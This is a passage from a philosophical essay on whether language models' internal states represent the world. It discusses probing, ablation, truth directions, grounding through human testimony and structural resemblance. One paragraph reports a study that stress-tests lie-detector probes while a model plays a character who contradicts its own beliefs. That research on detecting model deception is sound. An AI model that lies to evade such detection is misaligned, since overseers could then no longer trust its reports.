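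An embedding, the whole vector for a word or token, can also be a vehicle. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) distinguishes static from contextualised embeddings. A word's static embedding is the same wherever the word occurs. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, builds contextualised embeddings from it. Only a contextualised embedding can encode that "cat" is part of the subject of "the cat is on the mat".

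Fintan Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that we don't have to choose one kind of vehicle, because brains and natural languages also seem to have several. Some of a transformer's representations are merely nominal, such as the number that stands for a token in the model's vocabulary, which usually bears no meaningful relation to what the token means. Other content is in directions in activation space or in the distances between activations. Attention heads, the components that pass information between words, compute something like these distances when they compare the vectors for different words. Mallory contrasts transformers with older recurrent networks, which compressed a passage into one vector and had no operation for comparing embeddings.

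Mallory accepts a relation between vehicles as a structural representation only if some computation acts on it. Vectors can vary along many dimensions that no later operation is sensitive to, and on his view these dimensions don't contribute to structural representation. He originally also required that no two vehicles share a content, but he has since accepted Corey Maley's objection that there was no good reason to exclude redundancy. His pluralism about vehicles is plausible, but it means researchers have to check whether the network uses each of more kinds of vehicle.

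### The consumer of a word vector

Mallory's other paper looks for content in word2vec, a much simpler network that Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013 to produce static word embeddings. In one version, the network receives a word w and predicts which words occur near it. It has a vector v for each word as an input and a second vector u for each word as a possible neighbour. The probability it gives to a neighbour c is

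P(c | w) = exp(u_c · v_w) / Σ_k exp(u_k · v_w)

where the dot stands for multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the results, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training adjusts both sets of vectors to make the actual neighbours more probable.

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a consumer-based theory to this algorithm. The natural candidate for the consumer is the second half of the network, which turns a word's vector into probabilities for neighbouring words. On Millikan's theory, the vector's content then depends on what made this consumer succeed. The consumer succeeded when it predicted a word's neighbours, and the vector helped when it matched the words that tend to appear near it. This fits Mallory's conclusion that the descriptive contents of word embeddings are facts about the contexts in which words appear.

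He also calls embeddings pushmi-pullyu representations, Millikan's term for representations that both describe how things are and direct what to do about it. A bee's dance, for example, indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees there. Similarly, we can understand the vector for "tea" as describing the word's usual neighbours and directing the second half of the network to make those neighbours probable. Mallory adds that embeddings meet Millikan's conditions for iconic representation, on which certain changes to the vehicle correspond to changes in its content. In the dance, changing the angle of the waggle changes the direction it indicates. In word2vec, the vector from "man" to "woman" is similar to the vector from "king" to "queen".

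On this analysis, embeddings can be wrong. If a rare word occurs only twice in the training text, both times alongside unusual words, its vector may misrepresent the contexts in which people generally use it. But the vector for "unicorn" isn't about unicorns, so it can't be wrong about them. For this network at least, Mallory's result therefore supports the worry that networks represent only how people talk.

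Extending the result to language models is a further step. Mallory starts with word2vec because it is relatively simple, with no attention heads or fine-tuning, according to the abstract of his talk at Umeå University. In a transformer, dozens of layers may use the same vector for different purposes, and post-training changes what counts as success. Even with word2vec, people often discard the second half of the network after training and use the vectors in a search engine or a classifier. Millikan could reply that the discarded half still determines the original content, because it is the consumer that explains why the vectors are as they are. But then a classifier trained to sort film reviews would be using representations of word contexts for a job unrelated to predicting neighbouring words.

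### Testing for information

Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers a definition of the consumer that works for any layer of any network. Pick a layer and record its activations. The layers before it form an upstream system, which produces the activations, and the layers after it form a downstream system, which uses them. She then proposes three criteria for saying that the activations represent a property of the input:

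- Information: the activations bear information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations for a particular input could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding takes these criteria from existing theories and intends them as components of more than one of those theories. She contributes an experiment for each one. The experiments require a task, which she treats as a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is.

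One of her examples uses BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Given "The man with the children ___ at us", BERT correctly gives a higher probability to "waves" than to "wave". This may be because its activations represent the subject as singular and it uses this representation to predict the verb, despite the plural noun in between.

Researchers test for information by training a probe, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT. To test whether BERT's activations carry information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, researchers record the activations for many labeled sentences and train the probe to predict the labels from them. They then test the probe on new sentences. It succeeds if its average error on these, measured by −log p as in pre-training, is below some threshold.

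A successful probe sets a minimum on how much information the activations carry, because the probe's expected error is never smaller than H(Z | h), the uncertainty about the grammatical number Z that remains given the activation vector h. If half the subjects are singular, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an expected error of 0.1 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about number. Harding also argues that success on new sentences meets Shea's requirement that a correlation be exploitable, since a coincidental correlation would not hold in new sentences.

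Strictly, the vehicle in her account is the whole pattern of activations across the task's inputs. A single vector carries information only relative to some way of decoding it, just as a ship's flag signals something only because the ship could have flown a different one.

As with Othello-GPT, a powerful probe might compute the answer itself instead of extracting it from the network. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on scrambled labels. If it still succeeds, it can memorise, and its success with the real labels is much weaker evidence about what the network represents.

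### Testing for use

Researchers can test whether BERT uses the information about number by removing it, which is called ablation, and seeing whether BERT gets worse at choosing the verb. This is difficult because they must remove the information in the form that the later layers decode and leave everything else unchanged.

Nobody knows in advance how the later layers decode the information. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for them. She would admit only probes that are plausible models of what the later layers do, for example because they are linear and no larger than necessary. If a changes the activation vector h, it must make every such probe g for number less certain:

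H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

It must also leave the probes for every other property almost unchanged. For a probe g_Y for some other property Y, this means that

D_KL(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Without this second condition, an ablation might destroy BERT's information about which words depend on which. BERT would then get the verb wrong for that reason, and the researchers would mistakenly conclude that it had been using the information about number.

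Finally, the output has to get worse in the expected way. Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the ablation moves both to about 50%, that is good evidence that the model was using the information about number. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, it may be performing the task worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural.

Real experiments only approximate this test. In one common method, researchers train a linear probe, delete the part of the activation vector it relies on, train another probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. Harding points out that a non-linear probe can still recover the property, and that the deletions may remove information about other properties. In another method, researchers swap in the activations from a sentence that differs only in the property of interest, such as "The men with the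 children". This works well for simple sentences, but it assumes the model represented the second sentence correctly.

Similar experiments can test sparse features. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran one on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". When they suppressed the feature they had labelled "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". This meets the demand for an expected change, because the model still rhymed and avoided only the labelled word. The result is much better evidence than the label alone that the model uses the feature.

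Harding accepts that the evidence comes in degrees, and that two properties may be so closely correlated in the training data that no intervention changes one without the other. She says it may then be genuinely indeterminate which of them the activations represent. The same problem arises for the frog and the fly, although with a network researchers can at least edit the activations directly to look for a difference.

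### Testing for error

A network misrepresents number when its activations generally carry information about number, but on a particular occasion its later layers treat the input as having a property it lacks. If the activations carry no information about number, the network doesn't represent number at all, so it can't misrepresent it.

Harding imagines that BERT has wrongly classed the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher edits the activations so that the outputs of the part-of-speech probes move towards "noun" while those of the probes for other properties stay the same. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word. In general, activations misrepresent a property if correcting them improves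 the output in an expected way.

This improves on calling any wrong output a misrepresentation, because it locates the mistake in a particular state. But the test requires researchers to supply the correct label and the measure of a good output. Harding stipulates the task to avoid having to settle whether a model's states have content independently of human interpretation, and she describes representation in this sense as relative to a task.

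The choice of task hardly matters for grammatical number, since the right number would usually improve the output whether the task is to predict text or to write grammatically, but it matters a great deal for popular falsehoods. Suppose a model's activations treat the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon as true, and researchers edit them to treat it as false. If the task is to answer questions correctly, the edit improves the output, so the activations were in error. If the task is to predict texts that mostly repeat the claim, the same edit to the same activations makes the output worse, so by Harding's test the activations were not in error.

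### Can a text predictor be wrong about the world?

The philosopher in the dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* objects that a language model's output contains no error once we set the interpreter aside. When a model outputs that the earth is flat, we can call this a mistake only relative to what we understand by the sentence, as with a false sentence in Wikipedia. By the standard of the model's own task, which is to predict the next token, it may be doing well.

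Some accounts of what language models model would support this. Colin Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, argues that they model the text they were trained on. Quentin Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that they represent a class of appropriate linguistic production that their makers construct, and do not directly represent the world by linguistic means. If either is right, it is natural to judge a model's states by how well they match the text or the class. However, both accounts are about the model as a whole, and a state inside it could still represent something else. An accurate model of what doctors write might contain states that represent diseases, because doctors write about them.

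The objection also doesn't remove error altogether. A model that misrepresents whether a subject is singular or plural will usually predict the text badly, so its activations are wrong even by the standard of prediction. And a false output need not come from a false representation. A model writing lines for a character who believes the earth is flat may represent both the earth's shape and the character's opinion correctly and still output a falsehood.

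The remaining case is a model that represents a falsehood as true and predicts well because of it. Here the dialogue suggests looking at what training optimised a state to do. If training optimised a state to be active when horses are present, its activity in response to a cow at night is a malfunction. This teleosemantic answer works only if training did optimise the state to respond to horses and not to text about horses.

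A commenter on the dialogue proposes to explain error without functions. On this view, activating the horse state for the cow is a mistake if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what we would see if we pointed a torch at the animal. Its advantage is that it allows errors about things that never affected anyone's survival. But a text-trained model predicts more text. If most texts repeat a falsehood and a few correct it, a model that represents it as true will do badly on the corrections. If no text corrects it, the model's predictions never fail, so by this standard it has made no mistake. The proposal therefore allows a text predictor to make errors only where texts disagree.

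### Probes for truth and belief

Some researchers have trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones. In a standard procedure, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark train a linear probe on a model's activations for plain factual statements such as "Paris is in France". If the probe succeeds on new statements, a direction in activation space, often called a truth direction, separates true statements from false ones.

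The direction the probe finds may not represent truth. In most collections of facts, the true statements are also statements people usually make and accept, so truth and popularity occur together, as ripeness and redness did in the apple experiment. For that experiment, Pohl and colleagues recommend using a variety that can be green when ripe. The equivalent here is to test the probe on falsehoods that most people believe and truths that most people deny.

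Even then, the results would be hard to interpret. If the probe classes a popular falsehood as true, the direction may track popularity, or it may track truth while the model misrepresents this statement. The probe's output is the same either way. A better test is to edit the activations along the direction. The edit should change what the model infers from the statement if the model uses the direction for truth, and its estimate of how many people would agree if it uses the direction for popularity. When Marks and Tegmark edited activations, their models labelled false statements as true and true ones as false. This is good evidence that the models use the direction, but the labels could flip whether they use it for truth or for popularity.

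Recent results suggest that truth directions are less general than early successes implied. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that not all language models have a consistent truth direction, and that having one is closely related to how capable the model is. Where the direction exists, simple probes can find it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the directions are reliable mainly when a model only has to recall a fact, and become unreliable when it has to compute and store intermediate results to assess a statement. The findings also depend heavily on the layer, and activations in early layers seem to reflect surface features of the text. A general representation of truth should work for statements that require calculation as well as for remembered facts, so these failures suggest that many probes find something narrower, such as a match with remembered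 facts.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) comes closer to separating truth from belief. It compares falsehoods that people of a particular era believed with falsehoods that they did not. The paper acknowledges that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. But a probe trained to separate the two kinds of falsehood had a direction almost perpendicular to the truth direction. This is some evidence that the truth probe doesn't simply measure whether people have accepted a claim. It is weaker evidence that the probe doesn't measure present-day opinion, because modern texts mostly reject the old beliefs, so what is true and what people now say could still coincide for those statements.

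Other researchers ask what a model believes, which need not be true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as the position its assistant persona consistently states when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers asked each question five times and discarded those on which the assistant disagreed with the facts. They then tested whether eight earlier probes and a new one could recover the default belief while the model played a character who contradicts it. This design is sensible for detecting lies because it ensures that the model knows what it is contradicting. But it can't distinguish a probe for belief from a probe for truth, because the model's default beliefs match the facts on every question that was kept. The discarded questions, on which the model might be honestly wrong, would be the most useful for studying misrepresentation.

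Researchers can also look for beliefs without probes. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interpret it as a degree of belief, and test whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. They find that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs. This result makes it more likely that something inside these models plays a stable role across many prompts. But it doesn't identify the vehicle, and a model with a stable estimate of what most people think could behave much the same on questions where most people are right.

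### Is the restatement principled?

The new account of vehicles does well on the four tests for a principled change. It has independent grounds, because neuroscientists already treat the activity of populations of neurons as a vector. It keeps the explanatory role of representations, as the couplet shows, and it does not give content to every direction a probe can find, because it excludes directions the network never uses. It can also be wrong about a particular network, because suppressing a feature might have had no effect, or an unrelated one. The change is small for every theory discussed so far, because none requires a vehicle to be a single cell.

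Treating all the later layers as the consumer is a bigger change to Millikan's theory. Her consumers are mechanisms with functions of their own, whereas a researcher chooses where to draw the boundary of "everything after layer 12". A defender could argue that training shaped those later layers to work with what the earlier ones supply, which would make this a medium change that widens her condition. Shea's theory needs almost no modification because he had already dropped the separate consumer, for reasons unrelated to AI.

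The standard of error is the weak point. Stipulating a task is a reasonable way to run an experiment, which is all Harding claims for it. As part of a theory of content, it would replace the selected-effects function with an observer's choice, which is a large change. It would also do badly on the third test. If we could choose any task, we could find an error in almost any state that a network uses, even one about unicorns in a word2vec vector trained only to predict neighbouring words. If a probe's failures could always be blamed on the wrong choice of task, no result would count against the claim that a state represents truth. A teleosemantic theory therefore can't take its standard of error from Harding's tests, and has to find one in how the network acquired its states.

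## Can a network represent the world through human texts and images alone?

On most of the theories discussed so far, a state can represent a feature of the world only if states of its kind have carried information about that feature. A model trained only on text is connected to railways or coconuts only through the people who wrote about them. The first major modification would allow the causal-informational relation between a state and a feature to run entirely through people. The best-known argument against this is a thought experiment about an octopus.

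### The octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment about an octopus to argue that a system with access only to text cannot learn what the text means. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models*, applies it to representation. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages along an underwater telegraph cable. A super-intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts B off and starts answering A itself, with the sort of message B would have sent. When A writes about coconuts, A means coconuts, but the octopus has never experienced coconuts and has no way to connect the signal to them, so it seems unable to represent them.

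As Williams points out, Bender and Koller asked whether such a system understands language, not whether it has internal states about the world. It is clearly odd to say that the octopus understands "coconut", but less odd to say that something in its brain carries information about coconuts, since coconuts affect what A writes and what A writes affects the octopus. The intuition that the octopus does not represent coconuts must therefore be that this causal chain is of the wrong kind.

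Williams adds that the story is strongest if causal or informational relations are the only way a state can get its content. Some replies appeal to structure instead. For example, *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the relations among text embeddings are rich enough to approximate sensory grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière defend the causal chain itself.

### The imprint of the world on text

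They are concerned with referential grounding, or whatever connects a representation to what it is about. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that only this one of their five kinds of grounding matters here, but says the problem remains unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière first claim that text bears the "imprint" of the world, because what people write depends partly on how things are. Some of the imprint is visible in the form of the language. "Veni, vidi, vici" lists three events in the order they happened, and words for closely related things tend to appear close together in a sentence. More of it lies in the statistics of which words occur together. They conclude that form and meaning are much harder to separate than Bender and Koller assumed.

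The imprint is distorted, though. The phrase "black sheep" is more common in English than "white sheep", although most sheep are white, because people tend to mention what is unusual and because the phrase also has a figurative meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves say that the patterns reflect how people categorise things and what they find salient. Text therefore mixes information about the world with information about its writers.

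Next they argue that people rely on indirect chains too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only from what others have said or written, but their thoughts can still be about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in the same chain of testimony, so its states can be about uranium in the same way.

One might object that a model's content would then depend on people. They reply that a model's state about uranium would owe its origin to people but would not need anyone to interpret it now, unlike a sentence that ants happen to trace in the sand, which means something only if someone interprets it. They call such states non-basic representations, because their content derives partly from other states that already have content. Shape detectors in the visual system are also non-basic, because they build on edge detectors.

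A theory can use a chain of testimony to explain a network's content without being circular, as long as it first explains people's content without mentioning networks. The order matters because the theory aims to explain content without relying on anything that already has it, and testimony already has content. But the theory then cannot treat a network as a second, independent case of content arising where there was none before.

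### How much information gets through

Suppose that a model has an internal state that takes one of two values when it processes the name of a town, and that these values correlate with whether the town has a railway station. Half the towns have one. The training text contains one report about each town, and 90% of the reports are correct. The state agrees with the report for 95% of the towns, whether or not the report is correct. It then matches the facts when both steps go right, or when both go wrong and the errors cancel out:

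0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

To convert this into bits, let H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is the uncertainty that remains when one of two answers has probability p. Before we look at the state, we are uncertain by 1 bit about whether a given town has a station. The information the state carries about the station, and about the report, is

I(state; station) = 1 − H(0.86) ≈ 0.42 bits

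I(state; report) = 1 − H(0.95) ≈ 0.71 bits

The first figure supports Coelho Mollo and Millière on one point. The state carries a good deal of information about stations, although the model has had no direct contact with one. It would carry the same amount if an automatic sensor at each station had printed the reports with the same error rate. The amount depends only on how reliable the links between station and model are, so it doesn't matter that one of them is a person.

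The second figure is larger, and no other choice of numbers would make it smaller than the first. If stations affect the state only through the reports, the state cannot carry more information about the stations than about the reports, a result called the data processing inequality. So if we assign each state the content it correlates with most strongly, the model's state represents the content of the report rather than the station.

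But this rule would give absurd results for animals. A fly affects a frog's brain only through the light that reaches the frog's retina. The frog's firing pattern therefore carries at least as much information about that light as about the fly, so the rule implies that it represents the light. This is the distality problem again. The argument that networks represent text merely because text is the closer correlate relies on the same rule, which almost nobody accepts for frogs.

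Holding the text fixed and varying the world would not settle whether the model's state is about text or the world either. If someone demolished a station and nobody wrote about it, the state would stay the same. But a good enough film of a fly would produce the same firing pattern in a frog as a real fly, so the unchanged state does not prove that it is about text.

Models usually learn from many texts, which changes the comparison. Suppose each town has three reports, each correct 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority of the three is then correct 97.2% of the time. If the state agrees with the majority 95% of the time, it matches the facts for about 92% of towns but matches any particular report for only about 87%. The state now correlates more strongly with the station than with any one text. Its strongest correlate is still textual, however, because it agrees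 with the majority of the reports more often than with the facts. The station's advantage over single reports also depends on independent errors, and it disappears if the second and third writers copied the first.

Measurements of information can therefore rule out some contents. If nobody recorded how many people stood on a platform one morning in 1890, and nobody could work it out from other records, then no state of the model carries information about the number, and on an informational theory the model cannot represent it. Such measurements can also show that a state meets the first condition for representing stations, but not whether it represents stations or reports of stations. Settling that requires something else, such as a function, which will depend on what training rewards.

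### Words without the things they refer to

An anonymous reviewer suggested to Williams that a model's states might correlate with occurrences of the word "coconut", which correlate with coconuts near the speaker. Williams sees a significant problem with this suggestion, because people constantly talk about things that are absent, past, future, merely possible or fictional, so words often occur without their referents nearby.

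This is a good objection to the reviewer's version of the chain. In most texts, the word "coconut" is very weak evidence that a coconut was present when the writer used it. But the railway example relies on a different correlation, between what a sentence states and what is true. "The town had a station until 1964" is evidence about the town even if the writer has never been there and the station is gone. Testimony is useful in large part because it can inform readers about absent things.

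The correlation also doesn't have to be with the presence of an object. Across hundreds of fruits, the position of each fruit's name in a model's activation space might correlate with the fruit's colour or sweetness. The model's states would then carry information about what fruits are like, regardless of where the writers were when they wrote.

Fiction and falsehood do reduce the information. Suppose half the reports about stations come from novels and are no more accurate than a coin toss. The reports are then correct 70% of the time, the state matches the facts 68% of the time, and the information falls from 0.42 bits to about 0.10. But as Shea's predator example showed, even a weak correlation can be worth relying on. A model could also recover most of the loss by learning to distinguish novels from railway timetables. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model does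 so, and Williams's objection gives no reason to expect that models generally don't.

Williams does not try to evaluate informational accounts fully, so he may have meant the objection to do only this. The objection shows that the relevant correlations hold between a model's states and whole patterns of statements. Anyone who claims that a model represents coconuts should say which facts about coconuts its states vary with.

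### Depending on testimony for everything

A text-only model depends on testimony for all of its representations, whereas people depend on it for only some of theirs. Perhaps testimony gives content to a reader's thoughts about uranium only because she can build on her own experience, such as lifting heavy things and seeing silvery ones. If so, the uranium argument does not extend to a system with no experience to build on. Harnad makes the same point with his dictionary example.

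Coelho Mollo and Millière considered a form of this objection in the first version of their paper. In this form, direct contact provides basic cases that other representations build on. They replied that people acquire many representations without such contact, often from others who acquired them the same way. People can acquire a representation of uranium this way, but that doesn't answer the objection, which is about what a person brings to the testimony from elsewhere.

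How much it matters that a model relies entirely on testimony depends on what direct contact with the world is supposed to contribute. Direct contact clearly helps people check what they read. Someone who doubts that a town has a station can go and look, whereas a text-only model can only compare texts with one another. Being unable to look affects how reliable the model's states are, but an unreliable state can still have content. For example, vervets sometimes give eagle calls at clouds, and those calls still mean that there is an eagle.

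Direct contact may also be necessary for understanding. Someone blind from birth can know that ripe bananas are yellow and refer to the colour when she says so, but most people would say there is something about yellow she does not grasp. That is a reason to doubt that a text-only model fully understands "yellow", but not to doubt that it has a state about yellow. It also suggests that the intuition about the octopus is better evidence about understanding than about representation.

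The remaining possibility is that a system must have some direct contact with the world before any of its states can be about anything outside it. Human cases cannot settle this, because everyone who has learned language has used at least one sense. We could imagine taking away someone's direct experience one kind at a time, first of metals, then of colours, and so on until none was left. There is no obvious step at which her thoughts about uranium would stop being about uranium, but this doesn't show that they would still be about uranium after the last step.

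Still, it is hard to see why the system itself must have that contact. Testimony has to begin with people who saw or measured things, and the chain from uranium to the model begins with such people. A theorist who requires the model to have a direct link of its own should be able to explain what that link adds to a state's content, apart from reliability and understanding. None of the informational theories in this debate offers an obvious answer. Theories that begin with the senses do, but they leave people's thoughts about distant or unobservable things largely unexplained.

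### Images, recordings and robots

A network trained on photographs also depends on people, who choose and frame the scenes, but its information about what is in those scenes doesn't pass through anyone's beliefs. In "Transparent Pictures" (1984), the philosopher Kendall Walton imagined an explorer who returns from the jungle with pictures of dinosaurs. Sketches would show what the explorer believed he saw, and he may have been hallucinating, but a camera would have recorded whatever was in front of it, so his beliefs would hardly matter. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that images may give more direct access than language to some properties, such as shapes.

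They nevertheless hold that neither multimodality (training on images or other data besides text) nor having a body is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding. The testimony argument is part of their case that neither is necessary. To argue that neither is sufficient, they begin with Harnad's own solution to the grounding problem, which was to connect symbols to representations derived from the senses. They object that this connects one representation to another and doesn't explain how the sensory representations get their content.

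The first version of their paper illustrates this with an imaginary "S-model" trained on "sensorigraphs", sensory recordings that would form a much larger and richer dataset than any existing collection of images and captions. The S-model could link the word "coconut" to detailed recordings of coconuts. But it would learn passively from stored data, and no coconut would be affecting its sensors during training. If a current causal chain from the object to the senses were necessary, even this model would lack it. And if grounding consisted in linking word vectors to sensation vectors, we would still have to explain what the sensation vectors are about.

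The thought experiment is a good argument against assuming that adding a camera solves the problem, but it doesn't show that sensory data make no difference. The recordings would carry information about coconuts that didn't depend on anyone's beliefs about them, so a theorist who objects specifically to learning from other people's claims should worry less about the S-model than about a text-only model.

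CLIP is a multimodal model with one network that encodes images and another that encodes captions. Training makes matching pairs of vectors more similar and mismatched pairs less similar. In the first version of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière concluded that CLIP is not referentially grounded, because they saw no obvious way for this training to give its states functions that involve the world. That seems too harsh by their own standards. They also suggested that predicting moves in a board game might lead a model to track the board. Matching pictures of dogs to captions about dogs might equally lead a model to track dogs, so they need to explain why the board game model is a better candidate for grounding than CLIP.

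Their robot example is more convincing. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps, which a robot then carries out. The language model's weights do not change when the robot succeeds or fails. Apples affect the robot's cameras and arm, but this contact does not help explain why the language model has the states it does.

In a 2020 experiment by Hill and colleagues, learning did depend on what happened to the objects. A simulated agent explored a three-dimensional virtual room and, when it looked at an unfamiliar object, received a sentence such as "This is a dax". The experimenters then moved everything around, told the agent to pick up a dax, and rewarded it only if it did. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that this agent's states refer to the virtual objects. They make a similar point about recent robot models, in which training links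 perception, action and success.

These comparisons support the claim that a body or a camera is not sufficient. They also suggest that direct contact with the world matters most when it affects which states training keeps. If so, direct contact contributes mainly to the function condition, and its contribution to the informational condition is a matter of degree. In the published 2026 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière kept the stronger claim that language models can meet both conditions without multimodality or embodiment.

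### Words that inherit their reference

Some philosophers think a model's words refer to things in the world because people's words do. Many people know of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms of arithmetic, which, according to Saul Kripke, Richard Dedekind discovered first. These people still refer to Peano when they say "Peano", because they picked up the name through a chain of speakers that leads back to him. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) applies this idea to language models. A model receives only text, but the text has a history that connects it to things, and this may be enough for the model's words to refer.

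*Making AI Intelligible*, by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2021), proposes a more general method. It takes theories of reference designed for people and removes whatever is peculiar to people. One of its examples is a program that classes some loan applicants as "high risk". On this approach, the output's meaning can depend on how the program's history connects it to an existing use of the term, even if the program lacks a human speaker's psychology.

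*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* applies theories from Gareth Evans and Millikan to language models. Evans divided the users of a name into those who know its bearer and supply the practice of using the name with information, and those who use the name without knowing the bearer. A language model could at most belong to the second group. On Millikan's theory, people keep reproducing a word because earlier uses served some purpose for speakers and hearers, and a model's outputs are further copies of such words. The paper concludes that the outputs can be meaningful even if the models don't meet the conditions for mental content.

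That conclusion also shows why these accounts don't settle whether a network's internal states represent anything. When a printer produces a page about Troy, the word "Troy" on the page refers to the city, but nothing inside the printer represents it. Frogs, by contrast, have internal states about their prey but no words. Unlike Mandelkern and Linzen, Coelho Mollo and Millière start with the content of a model's internal states and argue that its outputs have meaning because those states help to produce them.

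A defender also cannot easily get from inherited reference to internal content. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she learned it from. If a model needs such an intention, it must already have an internal state with content, and the reference of its words cannot explain how that state got its content. If it needs no intention, its words may refer very easily, but so do the printer's. Cappelen and Dever can accept the second option as a theory of what outputs mean, but it does not identify which of the network's activations, if any, are about Troy.

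### Is the indirect relation a principled change?

There are good reasons, independent of AI, to allow human mediation. Millikan argued in *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000) that hearing someone say that it is raining is another way of perceiving rain, much like hearing it on the roof. She was writing about people, and a theory that could not account for testimony would already be inadequate for them. This argument is strong for systems that learn some things from others, but there is no human precedent for learning everything that way. For systems that do, the best argument is that nobody has identified what direct contact with the world would add to content.

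Representation also keeps its explanatory role under this change. If a model usually answers questions about stations correctly, that is partly because its states match the facts about stations. A rival explanation could mention only the reports, but to explain why the answers are usually correct, it would have to add that the reports are too.

Indirect relations are even more common than direct ones, so if they were enough for content, far too many things would have it. For example, a photocopier that has just scanned a railway timetable contains states that carry information about trains. The modification passes the third test only if the theory still requires that the system use the information and that the state have the function of carrying it, and Coelho Mollo and Millière keep both requirements.

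A state that gets its information through people should become less accurate as their reports do, and should contain nothing about matters that left no trace in the record. Where several independent reports disagree, a model that combines them should match the facts more often than any one report does. Researchers can test these predictions by training small models on invented towns whose facts they control. If the states followed only the most recent report, for example, the case that they carry combined testimony about the towns would be much weaker. But states that represented what most people reported would pass the same tests, so passing them would not establish that the content is about the towns.

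The size of the change depends on the theory. Shea's theory needs only a small change, because it requires only a correlation that the system can exploit, however many people stand between the system and the world. Millikan's also needs only a small change, since she already treats language as a way of perceiving. Dretske's strict notion of indication requires certainty, which an 86% match does not provide, so his theory would need a medium-sized change, though it would need the same change to cover most human testimony. Neander's theory is limited to perception, so extending it to states that respond to sentences about stations would take at least a medium-sized change, and she would have to explain why those states respond to the station and not to the sentence.

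## Can structural resemblance replace causal contact?

Some philosophers think internal states can represent things partly through structural correspondence, as a map does. If they are right, a text-only network might represent colours or cities because the relations among its states mirror those among colours or cities, even though no colour or city has ever affected it directly. Williams sets out what this would require and what evidence would support it.

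### The map in the rat's hippocampus

Suppose a and b are internal states, R is a relation between such states, and S is a relation between things outside. A mapping f from states to things is a structural correspondence if

R(a, b) holds exactly when S(f(a), f(b)) holds

R and S can be very different relations, and in real systems the match is only approximate.

The standard biological example of structural resemblance is place cells in the rat's hippocampus. Each place cell fires mainly when the rat is in one particular location in a familiar place. Cells for neighbouring locations have strong excitatory connections to each other, so they tend to fire together. If f maps each cell to its location, cells that tend to fire together map to locations that are close together. Several models of route planning propose that the rat uses these connections "offline", before it moves, to find the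 shortest way to a goal. If these models are correct, the rat reaches its goal quickly partly because the connections among its place cells match the layout of the place.

The rat still has causal contact with the places it represents. Each cell fires when the rat is in a particular spot, and this correlation determines which cell goes with which place. The structure adds information about how the places are connected.

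Structure alone usually can't determine which state corresponds to which thing. Suppose a network has twelve states for the months, arranged in an evenly spaced ring in calendar order. Turning the ring by one month leaves every distance between states unchanged, and so does reflecting it. With twelve possible turns, each with or without a reflection, 24 mappings from states to months preserve all the distances. In a language model, one of these states is connected to April because the word "April" produces it. A text-only model therefore still depends on words, and on the people who use them, to connect its structure to the world.

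### Why resemblance is cheap

We can pair any three neurons that have different firing rates with any three mountains that have different heights, so that faster-firing neurons go with taller mountains. "Fires faster than" then mirrors "is taller than", but the neurons don't represent the mountains. Max Newman raised a general version of this problem in 1928. If we may choose the relations freely, we can find a structural match between almost any two collections with the same number of members.

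Most defenders of structural accounts therefore also require exploitation, which Williams divides into two questions. One, causal sensitivity, is whether later processing responds to the relation among the internal states. Shea imagines neurons whose slight differences in colour happen to mirror something in the environment. Nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour, so these differences don't represent anything.

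Success relevance requires that the system do better at its task when the internal relation matches the external one more closely. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to the distances between its activity patterns, their match with the asteroids doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

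### A match with the world or with words?

A model's states could match part of the world without representing it, even if the match is not a coincidence. Williams points out that the states may match the world only because they match word statistics, which themselves match the world. For example, people use "turquoise" and "navy" in some of the same contexts, partly because the colours are similar. A model whose states mirrored those patterns of use would also mirror the similarities between colours, but it might exploit only its match with the patterns of use.

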